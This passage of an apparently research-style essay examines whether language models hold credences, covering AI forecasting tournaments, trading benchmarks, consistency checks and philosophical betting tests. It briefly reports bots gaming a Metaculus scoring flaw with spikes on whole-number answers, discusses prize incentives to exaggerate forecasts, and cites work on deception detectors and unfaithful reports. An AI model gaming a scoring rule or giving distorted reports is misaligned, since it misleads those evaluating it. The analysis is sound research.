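The bots' apparent decline in early 2025 may reflect a change in question formats rather than worse forecasting. Wilson and Bash explain that the 2024 rounds had only yes-or-no questions, and that Metaculus added numerical and multiple-choice questions in the first quarter of 2025. Metaculus found that multiple choice was the bots' weakest format in the next round, with an average score of −32.9. Yes-or-no questions alone give a fairer comparison over time, and the bots' score on them rose from −14.8 in the second quarter of 2025 to −2.5 in spring 2026.

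The spring tournament had 173 bots and 297 scored questions, and ten professionals answered 99 of the questions. The professionals' team did better on 64% of the shared questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot.

The newest round was even closer, as Wilson (2026) reported on December 1 in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The gap of 0.26 points could easily be chance (p = 0.935), and only four of the ten professionals beat every bot. The change since spring was also too small to be significant, so the two rounds are clearer evidence of near parity than of further progress.

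Models have also gained on superforecasters in ForecastBench. In October 2025, the best model had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters. By July 2026, several systems had scores that were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters', according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from markets and forecasting sites.

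The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would do on today's questions, and it acknowledges that this estimate becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and update often. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is reasonable. *Not So Fast* also cited the professionals' large leads in Metaculus's tournaments as evidence against parity. The spring and summer results, in which the professionals made fresh forecasts and could confer, have since removed most of that support.

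Other evidence from 2026 supports the same conclusion. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) reported that in August, with the summer Metaculus Cup still running, bots held five of the top ten places in the tournament, which is open to everyone. De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that had a bot in the spring Cup. The best systems now seem to forecast ordinary questions about as well as the best people.

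### Comparing forecasts with positions

In trading tests, models make a choice as well as a forecast. Prophet Arena, a benchmark from 2025, scores models on accuracy, calibration and the return they would earn by trading in a prediction market. According to *Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark's main result was that frontier models matched the market's accuracy but didn't break even.

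A model that forecasts well and acts on its forecasts can still lose money. If it agrees with the market, it loses the cost of trading on every bet, such as the bookmakers' margin in the World Cup experiment. If a test makes it trade anyway, the resulting loss doesn't come from a gap between its beliefs and its actions.

Small forecasting errors make this worse. Suppose the market is right and the model's forecasts are the market price plus random error. The bets that look best under its forecasts will then be the ones where its errors are largest. If the model stakes more on those bets, it will lose more, even though its bets match its stated probabilities perfectly.

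*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, $10,000 each in real money to trade. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each model received prices and a list of its holdings, and could search the web, keep notes and place orders. Over 57 days on Kalshi, a US exchange, all six lost between 16.0% and 30.8%. On Polymarket they lost an average of only 1.1%, though they started there four weeks later and could choose from the whole market instead of a fixed list.

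The models had to submit orders and could include their reasoning, but they didn't have to give probabilities. We therefore can't tell from their losses whether a model traded against its forecasts or followed forecasts that were worse than the market's. Zhang and colleagues argue that profit is a harder test of forecasting than accuracy because a trader has to be right where the crowd is wrong. This makes profit useful for testing what a model knows about the world, but it is a poor test of whether the model acts on its beliefs.

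Wang and colleagues separated forecasts from trades by replaying one archive of forecasts under five trading rules. The forecasts came from an agent that had traded on Polymarket. All five rules used the same probabilities and prices.

| Trading rule | Trades | Return on money staked |
|---|---|---|
| $10 on every forecast that implied a profit | 58 | −10.7% |
| Same trades, with stakes proportional to the gap between forecast and price | 58 | −55.5% |
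| $10 where the gap was above 5 percentage points | 48 | −9.3% |
| $10 on trades that passed checks on confidence, liquidity and exposure | 42 | −4.7% |
| Same checks, with a quarter of the Kelly stake | 42 | +15.9% |

The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.329, worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time, yet one betting rule made a profit of $131 on them. That profit could be luck, since there were only 42 trades. Returns also varied so much between rules that a return is weak evidence about the probabilities behind it. The rule that scaled stakes with the gap followed the forecasts more closely than flat stakes did, but lost five times as much.

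In this agent, ordinary code turned the model's probability into a position, so the two agreed by design, as in the diagnostic method that computed the value of each test outside the model. To learn whether the model's own choices match its probabilities, an experimenter would have to let it choose its trades and record the probability it gives at the time of each one.

Even then, the comparison must account for the model's existing holdings. Suppose a trader with logarithmic utility has $40 in cash and 100 Yes shares priced at 0.60, and now gives the event a 65% probability. Under the Kelly formula, the trader should keep one eighth of its $100 total in Yes, or about 21 shares, and sell the other 79 even though it considers them underpriced. Someone who saw only the sale would think the trader had bet against its own forecast.

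### Forecasts that a trader could exploit

Some questions take decades to resolve, but consistency checks can test forecasts in the meantime. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1 point and, in another conversation, a 45% chance of winning by at least 5. The larger win includes the smaller one, so the second probability can't be higher. If each bet pays $1, a trader could buy the first from the model for $0.40, sell it the second for $0.45, and keep at least $0.05 whatever happened. Both bets pay out after a win by 5 or more and neither does after a loss, while a win by 3 earns the trader another dollar.

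Daniel Paleka and colleagues turned this idea into a general measure in their 2024 paper *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. Their program generates related questions from a starting question and collects a model's forecasts for all of them. It then applies the sure-loss argument to these open questions by calculating how much a trader could be sure of gaining from the inconsistencies.

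With log scores, the gain is the largest lead that a rival with consistent probabilities could guarantee:

max over consistent r of [min over outcomes of Σ (ln r_k − ln f_k)]

Here f_k is the probability the model gives to the correct answer to question *k*, and r_k is the rival's. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that a bill passes and a 50% chance that it fails. A rival who answers 60.4% and 39.6% will beat the model's total log score on the two questions by about 0.04 whether the bill passes or not. The size of this guaranteed lead measures many kinds of inconsistency on one scale. Paleka and colleagues found that models with smaller violations tended to get better Brier scores, so the check gives some indication of accuracy before the outcomes are known.

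Newer forecasting systems still fail simple consistency checks. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tested a GPT-5.1 forecaster with web search on 1,587 ForecastBench questions. They had another model write related questions, including the opposite of each original. The forecaster's probabilities for an event and its opposite should add up to 1, but the total was typically off by about 0.22 (an average squared error of 0.047).

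Some of this was random variation between runs. Averaging ten runs reduced violations by 42% for events whose probabilities should add up to 1 and by 53% for events where one implies another. If the errors were all random and independent, averaging should have removed at least two thirds of the first kind of violation. The forecaster therefore seems to have answered differently worded questions in systematically different ways, perhaps because each wording led it to different news or reasoning.

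Repairing the inconsistencies doesn't guarantee better forecasts. Yuan and colleagues found that moving the probabilities to the nearest consistent set removed every violation but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. A language model not trained for the task also made the forecasts fully consistent when asked to reconcile them, but its Brier score was 4.0% worse. Training a separate model to read the forecaster's reasoning on all the related questions worked best, improving the Brier score by 9.3% and removing most of the violations.

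### What the score leaves open

A high tournament score is strong evidence that a system's reports are accurate and, over many questions, well calibrated. But it reveals little about whether the system uses the same probabilities in its other choices, because in most tournaments bots only submit forecasts. This is worth checking because in Sun and colleagues' training experiments, models' reports improved but their decisions improved only slightly.

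The way a bot arrives at its forecast adds to the doubt. Metaculus uses a standard prompt that casts the model as a professional forecaster interviewing for a job. Before giving a probability, the model has to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and how each outcome could come about. The prompt also includes a reminder that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo. A model deciding whether to book a refundable flight may go through none of these steps and so act on a different probability.

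Many decisions also require conditional forecasts, which tournaments rarely include. For example, someone deciding whether to raise a price needs to know how likely sales are to fall if the price goes up. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, considers AI forecasters at least as good as the best people on traditional questions, but lists conditional forecasts as an open problem. A bot with an excellent record of forecasting whether sales will fall could still have poor credences about the effects of its own actions.

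### Prizes and extreme forecasts

A proper score doesn't guarantee honest reports when a prize depends on the total score. Metaculus divides its prize money in proportion to the square of each forecaster's total peer score, and a negative total wins nothing. Suppose a tournament has one question, every rival reports a 70% chance, and the forecaster agrees. Reporting 70% would score zero and win nothing. Reporting 99% would score about 35 and win money if the event happened. If it didn't, the score would be heavily negative but the forecaster would still win nothing, so the forecaster does better by exaggerating.

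Over many questions, this incentive fades. If a forecaster's scores are independent, with an average of μ and a standard deviation of σ, the expected square of the total over *N* questions is

(Nμ)² + Nσ²

Honest reports maximize a bot's mean score per question, μ, while exaggeration can raise the standard deviation, σ. The winning bot in spring 2026 averaged 18.9 points over 288 questions, and its confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 32. With n as the number of questions, σ²/n was therefore only about 1% of μ², and the bot had almost nothing to gain from exaggerating. For a bot that averages 2 points with the same n and σ, the two terms are about equal, and exaggerating is much more attractive. Metaculus calls its system "essentially proper" for tournaments with enough independent questions, but that description fits strong bots better than weak ones.

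The prizes influence the developer, who can build the incentive into the bot. The standard prompt mentions neither a score nor a prize, so it gives the model no incentive to exaggerate. But 38% of the winners in a fall 2025 survey had capped their bots' forecasts to avoid extreme values, since one confident mistake can cancel many small gains in score. If a model states 99.5% and the code submits 97%, the tournament scores the 97%, which reflects the developer's caution as well as the model's forecast.

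Developers have also exploited how some questions were scored. Some numerical questions have only whole-number answers, such as how many aircraft Airbus will deliver in a month, but Metaculus initially scored them as if decimals were possible. Bots could raise their scores by concentrating their forecasts in narrow spikes on the whole numbers. People couldn't easily do the same because they had to draw their forecasts on a screen. Metaculus converted these questions to a different format when it noticed the problem.

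### Whose credence gets the score

A bot is a program that may call several models many times before it submits a number. In the fall 2025 survey, winners made about 28 model calls per question and 86% of them combined several forecasts. Some also correct the result with Platt scaling, which adjusts a probability *p* to a new value *q*:

ln[q/(1 − q)] = a + b × ln[p/(1 − p)]

A developer chooses *a* and *b* to fit past outcomes. With *a* at 0 and *b* at 1.5, a forecast of 70% becomes 78%. Metaculus applied this method to bots' forecasts from two earlier rounds and improved their Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016. The corrected bots were better calibrated, although the models inside them had not changed.

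Combining several runs of one model is easier to defend as a measure of its credence. Smolin and Wilder also inferred a belief from many answers, and Yuan and colleagues' ten-run average had a Brier score 6.6% lower than a single run's. But the combined forecast can misrepresent what the model believes in any one conversation. Suppose five runs give 40%, 45%, 60%, 65% and 70%, and the bot submits the median of 60%. At a price of 0.55, that forecast implies buying Yes, but a model that acted on each run's estimate would buy No in two of the five.

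It is harder to tell whose credence a median across different models represents. The best open-source bot in the spring tournament included xAI's Grok because Grok's errors differed from those of the other models. If Grok forecasts 30%, GPT 50% and Claude 60%, the bot submits 50%, and it may be more accurate over a season than any model in it. The bot as a whole could still have credences in the functional sense if its forecasts guided its actions, but in a tournament it only submits forecasts.

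A model that reads a news article and revises its estimate has formed a new credence from evidence, as a person would. If that evidence is somebody else's probability, such as a market price, the model may really adopt it as its own estimate, but the score then mostly measures the crowd's knowledge. Good Judgment recounts an earlier finding that GPT-4.5's ForecastBench forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts, but a bot can still find a public market on the same subject.

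Metaculus's own bots would be a good starting point for a cleaner test. Each normally gives one model a news summary and the standard prompt, runs it five times, and combines the forecasts. An experimenter could save the five separate forecasts, give the same summary to the same model in new conversations, and offer it bets at several prices. Running the test with and without market prices in the summary would show how much the forecasts and the bets depend on the crowd's estimates.

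## What a match or a mismatch shows

Suppose an experimenter offers bets to a forecasting model and finds that they match its forecasts. The argument from this match to a credence has three premises:

1. The model's stated probabilities match its choices across many bets and wordings.
2. The best explanation is that one state of the model guides both.
3. A state that guides reports and choices in this way is a credence.

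A betting experiment can establish the first premise. The second depends on ruling out other explanations, and the third is the functional reading of credence, which some philosophers reject.

A mismatch between a model's report and its choice does not by itself show that the model has no credence. A credence of 70% leads a model to report 70% and accept an even bet only if the model reports its credence faithfully, holds the same belief in both conversations, wants the points, tolerates the risk, and calculates correctly. A mismatch shows that the model has no credence or that at least one of these other conditions is false, but it does not show which.

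*Why ChatGPT Doesn't Think* (2024) makes a related argument that ChatGPT isn't a thinker, because thinkers are rational by nature and ChatGPT doesn't respond correctly to its evidence. The difficulty is deciding how much rationality to require. In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Goldstein argues that any next-word predictor will give incoherent probabilities that a bettor could exploit. If Goldstein is right and credences must be perfectly coherent, no language model could have them, however well it did in a betting test.

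People would fail that standard too. Elliott points out in *Betting against the Zen Monk* (2019) that Ramsey clearly allowed for people with incoherent credences, since his sure-loss argument is about them. Incoherence also varies widely between models. Andrews and Sarkar calculated a guaranteed profit a hundred times larger for their worst model than for their best.

### Belief as a successful prediction

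The third premise is easiest to defend if we accept interpretationism. On this view, which Smolin and Wilder quote from Goldstein and Lederman, a system has beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by attributing them to it. Daniel Dennett described such systems in *Intentional Systems* (1971).

Lederman and Mahowald (2024) stress in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that, on this view, even very simple creatures can have beliefs, and that having beliefs doesn't require consciousness or intelligence.

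Prediction tests bear most directly on interpretationism. Smolin and Wilder tested almost exactly what this view requires when they fitted a rule to some kinds of decision and used it to predict another kind in a new setting. A match rate on one kind of bet is weaker evidence, because a simpler hypothesis may predict the bets equally well. The philosopher Patrick Maher, whom Elliott quotes, requires an interpretation to make better sense of an agent's preferences than any competing one. If a model nearly always defers, the hypothesis that it always defers predicts its choices as well as any credence does.

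### A state that the model uses

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) require more than successful prediction before attributing beliefs to a model. They doubt that behavior alone can reveal a model's beliefs, because a model can't receive the payments that encourage people to bet honestly and might not care about money. But researchers can inspect and alter a model's internal activity much more easily than a person's. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal state that marks claims as true or false, or as more or less probable, and propose four standards for counting it as a belief. A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

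| Standard | What it requires of the state | Behavioral tests that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It is mostly right about things the model should know | Scores on settled factual questions |
| Coherence | It obeys the rules of probability and survives rewording | Sure-loss and consistency checks |
| Uniformity | It works the same way for every subject | Predictions that carry over to new subjects |
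| Use | It guides what the model does | Bets, abstention and searches |

The first two standards, accuracy and coherence, are too weak on their own. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that distinguished true statements from false ones, but none of their statements contained a negation. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on one set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. A state that tracked what most Westerners believe could also be coherent, and accurate on every question with a settled answer.

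The use standard helps because a state that tracked popular opinion would count as the model's belief only if the model relied on that state. Yamin and colleagues present their sufficiency and monotonicity tests as a way to apply this standard. The tests check whether a model could be acting on its reported probability, but they don't identify an internal state.

A more direct test would change the internal state that a probe reads as the model's credence. Suppose the probe reads 0.4 for an event, and an experimenter alters the model's internal activity until it reads 0.6. At a price of 0.50, a model that uses this state should switch from buying No to buying Yes, and its stated probability should rise. If only the stated probability changed, the state would affect how the model reports probabilities but not how it bets. A probe that only reads a state, like the one Cheng and colleagues trained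 to predict when a model needs a tool, can't show whether the state affects what the model says or does.

The two approaches give different results for an example in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025), an imagined enormous table that stores a language model's answers to a long list of questions. The table would place the same bets as the model on those questions, so a prediction test couldn't distinguish them. But the table has no internal state that marks claims as true, so it would fail Herrmann and Levinstein's standards. Smith and colleagues hold that an internal representation may be enough for a belief but isn't necessary. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein examine internal representations and dispositions to act as separate questions, and betting tests mostly address dispositions.

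### Credences without preferences

Some philosophers object to linking credences so closely with preferences. Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that an agent could have credences without having any preferences. They imagine a Zen monk who believes that Mount Everest stands across the valley and that K2 does not, but is "indifferent among all things". Offering him bets would reveal nothing about his credences. If such a monk is conceivable, they argue, then having a credence can't consist in having certain preferences. They would treat degree of belief as a basic concept that needs no such definition.

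A common reply is that nobody could be that indifferent, since even a monk would rather see suffering end than be kicked in the shins. Elliott doesn't think this solves the problem, because two agents with ordinary desires can also have the same preferences but different credences. He replies instead that an agent's credences depend on what it *would* prefer if its desires were different.

Suppose two monks, Zee and Zed, want nothing. Zee thinks there is a 40% chance of rain, and Zed thinks there is a 70% chance. A bet that pays $1 if it rains is worthless to both, so they respond to it identically. If both began to want money but kept their beliefs, Zed would pay $0.55 for the bet and Zee would not. This difference in what they would do distinguishes their credences even while they want nothing.

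A language model that is indifferent to points may resemble the monk. It could bet at random and still have credences, so random bets alone don't show that it has none. Researchers can approximate Elliott's thought experiment by keeping a case fixed and changing the payoffs, but a prompt may not change the model's preferences. The prompt may also change the model's belief, as stating the penalties for errors seemed to do in the small models that Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues tested. Elliott's reply explains what a credence is and deliberately leaves open how to measure one.

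A bet can also change the credence it is meant to measure. Rabinowicz and Eriksson (2014) argue in *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference* that whether a person accepts a bet depends on the credence she would have after being offered it, which may differ from her current one. For example, a model in an ordinary conversation might assign a 5% chance to being in an experiment. If someone offered it an imaginary bet on that question, the offer would be strong evidence of an experiment, and the model could reasonably pay 0.90 for a Yes share. The market prices in Pal and colleagues' experiment may have had a similar but milder effect.

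### Inferring beliefs and desires together

Smith and colleagues describe beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing any two often lets an observer predict the third. If a dog wants a sandwich and believes nobody is watching, it will probably take the sandwich. Biologists can work backward from an animal's actions to its beliefs because they can guess most of its desires, such as to feed, flee, fight and mate. Nobody has a comparable list for language models, so an observer who sees only a model's choices has to infer both its beliefs and its desires.

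David Lewis narrowed the possible interpretations of a person by adding a principle of charity. As Elliott explains it, a good interpretation assigns a person the beliefs and desires that would be reasonable for someone who had lived that person's life. The principle helps less with a language model, because it is unclear what desires would be reasonable for something with its training.

A model's stated probability reveals its belief only if the report is faithful. Researchers also can't assume that a bet is better evidence than the report. When a person's words and actions conflict, we usually trust the actions more, but Smith and colleagues point out that speech and action aren't clearly distinct for a model in a conversation. If it writes "70%" in one conversation and "I decline" when offered a bet in another, both responses are text, and it isn't obvious which reveals the belief.

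Models acting as agents may provide better evidence of their credences, since a real order on an exchange is a clearer case of action than an imaginary bet. However, Prediction Arena didn't require models to state probabilities that researchers could compare with the orders.

A model may not have a precise credence, in which case even much better data would not reveal one. In Smith and colleagues' example, someone says he left his keycard at home, but there may be no fact about whether he believes it is on the bed, in a cupboard or in a coat pocket. Similarly, if a model accepts every bet that requires a credence of 0.6 or less and refuses every bet that requires 0.7 or more, there may be no fact about whether its credence is 0.63 or 0.66.

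### Other explanations of a match

When a model reports a probability and then bets in the same conversation, it may calculate the bet from the number it has just written. An experimenter can remove that number by using separate conversations, or change it by editing the transcript. Suppose a model reports 70%, and the experimenter changes this to 30% before offering a choice between buying Yes and buying No at 0.50. The model will buy No if it calculates from the number in the transcript, and Yes if it uses its own estimate.

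Sun and colleagues trained a model on matching reports and actions, and it learned to rely on the visible number. A reasoning model can still write a new number in each conversation, but this is less of a problem because it has to reach similar numbers from the evidence both times for its report and action to match.

A model might also imitate a sensible bettor. In human writing, people often call something likely and then bet on it, so a model could learn to do both without connecting them through a probability. An experimenter can test for this with choices where the sensible-sounding option is wrong. For example, refusing to bet on an unlikely event sounds sensible, but it is a mistake if the market underprices the event. Unfamiliar decisions are also useful because the model has fewer examples to imitate. If its choices still matched its probabilities in these cases, an interpretationist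 would say that it had credences, but Herrmann and Levinstein would still want to find the internal state responsible.

Two unrelated habits can also produce a high match rate. Suppose a model gives a probability above 50% on 90% of questions and accepts even bets on 90% of them. If the two habits are independent, they will agree on

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%

of questions. An experimenter can estimate this baseline by shuffling the reports among the questions and recalculating the match rate. A real match rate of 82% would then be no evidence that the model has a credence about each question.

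### Other explanations of a mismatch

In the first example of a mismatch, the model gave a bill a 70% chance of passing, then declined an even bet of 10 points that it would pass. The table shows how an experimenter could test four explanations for this that are compatible with the model having a credence.

| Explanation | Control | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The model had a different belief in each conversation | Copy the conversation with the bet and ask for the probability there | It now says 45% |
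| It has other preferences, such as avoiding risk | Offer the same bet on a wheel with a stated 70% chance of winning, and explain that the bet is worth 4 points on average | It still declines |
| It failed to work out the value of the bet | Offer the bet on the wheel without the explanation, then with it | It declines at first, then accepts |
| Its report was distorted | Offer a prize if the bill passes, or the same prize with a stated chance, and vary the chance. Repeat with a prize if the bill fails | It switches at 45% for passing and 55% for failing, but still reports 70% |

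The experimenter should repeat each control many times to separate a real difference from random variation. The results can also have more than one cause. Explaining the bet's value might suggest to the model that it ought to accept, so a change of mind wouldn't always mean it had miscalculated. In the last test, a dislike of unknown odds would lower both switch points.

A mismatch that none of these explanations covers is evidence against a credence, especially if no single probability fits the model's choices. OLMo 3 came close to this when it declined questions at one confidence threshold but answered them at a higher one, though random variation could explain some of those reversals.

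### Weights, conversation or persona

Comparing a report with a bet assumes that both come from the same believer. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) summarizes four candidates that the philosopher David Chalmers considers for what a user is talking to: the model itself, the hardware running it, a virtual instance that may run on several machines, or a thread, which is the series of computations within one conversation. Chalmers favors the thread. The model's weights alone are less plausible because they are stored numbers that can't compute anything until hardware runs them.

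If each conversation thread has its own credences, asking for a probability in one conversation and offering the bet in another tests two different believers. Putting both questions in one conversation avoids this problem but lets the model copy the probability it already gave. Smolin and Wilder avoided both problems by asking each question in a separate copy of the same reasoning.

Answers usually predicted one another best when they followed the same reasoning, but they still predicted one another somewhat when the reasoning differed. Instances of the same model therefore seem to start with similar beliefs, probably because they share weights.

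A credence might also belong to a persona, the character a model adopts. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then had great difficulty getting Gemini to drop the role. They think the instruction may really have changed Gemini's belief about its identity. When Gemini was given less plausible roles from a test of honesty, it almost always dropped them once told that it could stop role-playing.

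Pal and colleagues told their models to act as expert traders, so the bets may reflect what each model predicts a trader would believe. An experimenter could check this by asking for probabilities with and without the trader instruction. If the bets match only the probabilities given with the instruction, the credence behind them is better attributed to the trader persona than to the model as a whole.

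### Questions to ask about a published test

1. Did the model report and choose in separate conversations, or could it see its first answer when it gave the second?
2. Did the choice come with new information, such as a market price?
3. How often would reports and choices match by chance, given the model's habits?
4. How much do repeated answers vary, and how close are the probabilities to the decision threshold?
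5. Does the model choose correctly when the prompt states the probability?
6. What does the test assume about the model's preferences, and did the researchers check?
7. Does the result survive changes in wording, in the order of the options and in the persona?
8. Which model did the researchers test, and did it reason before answering?
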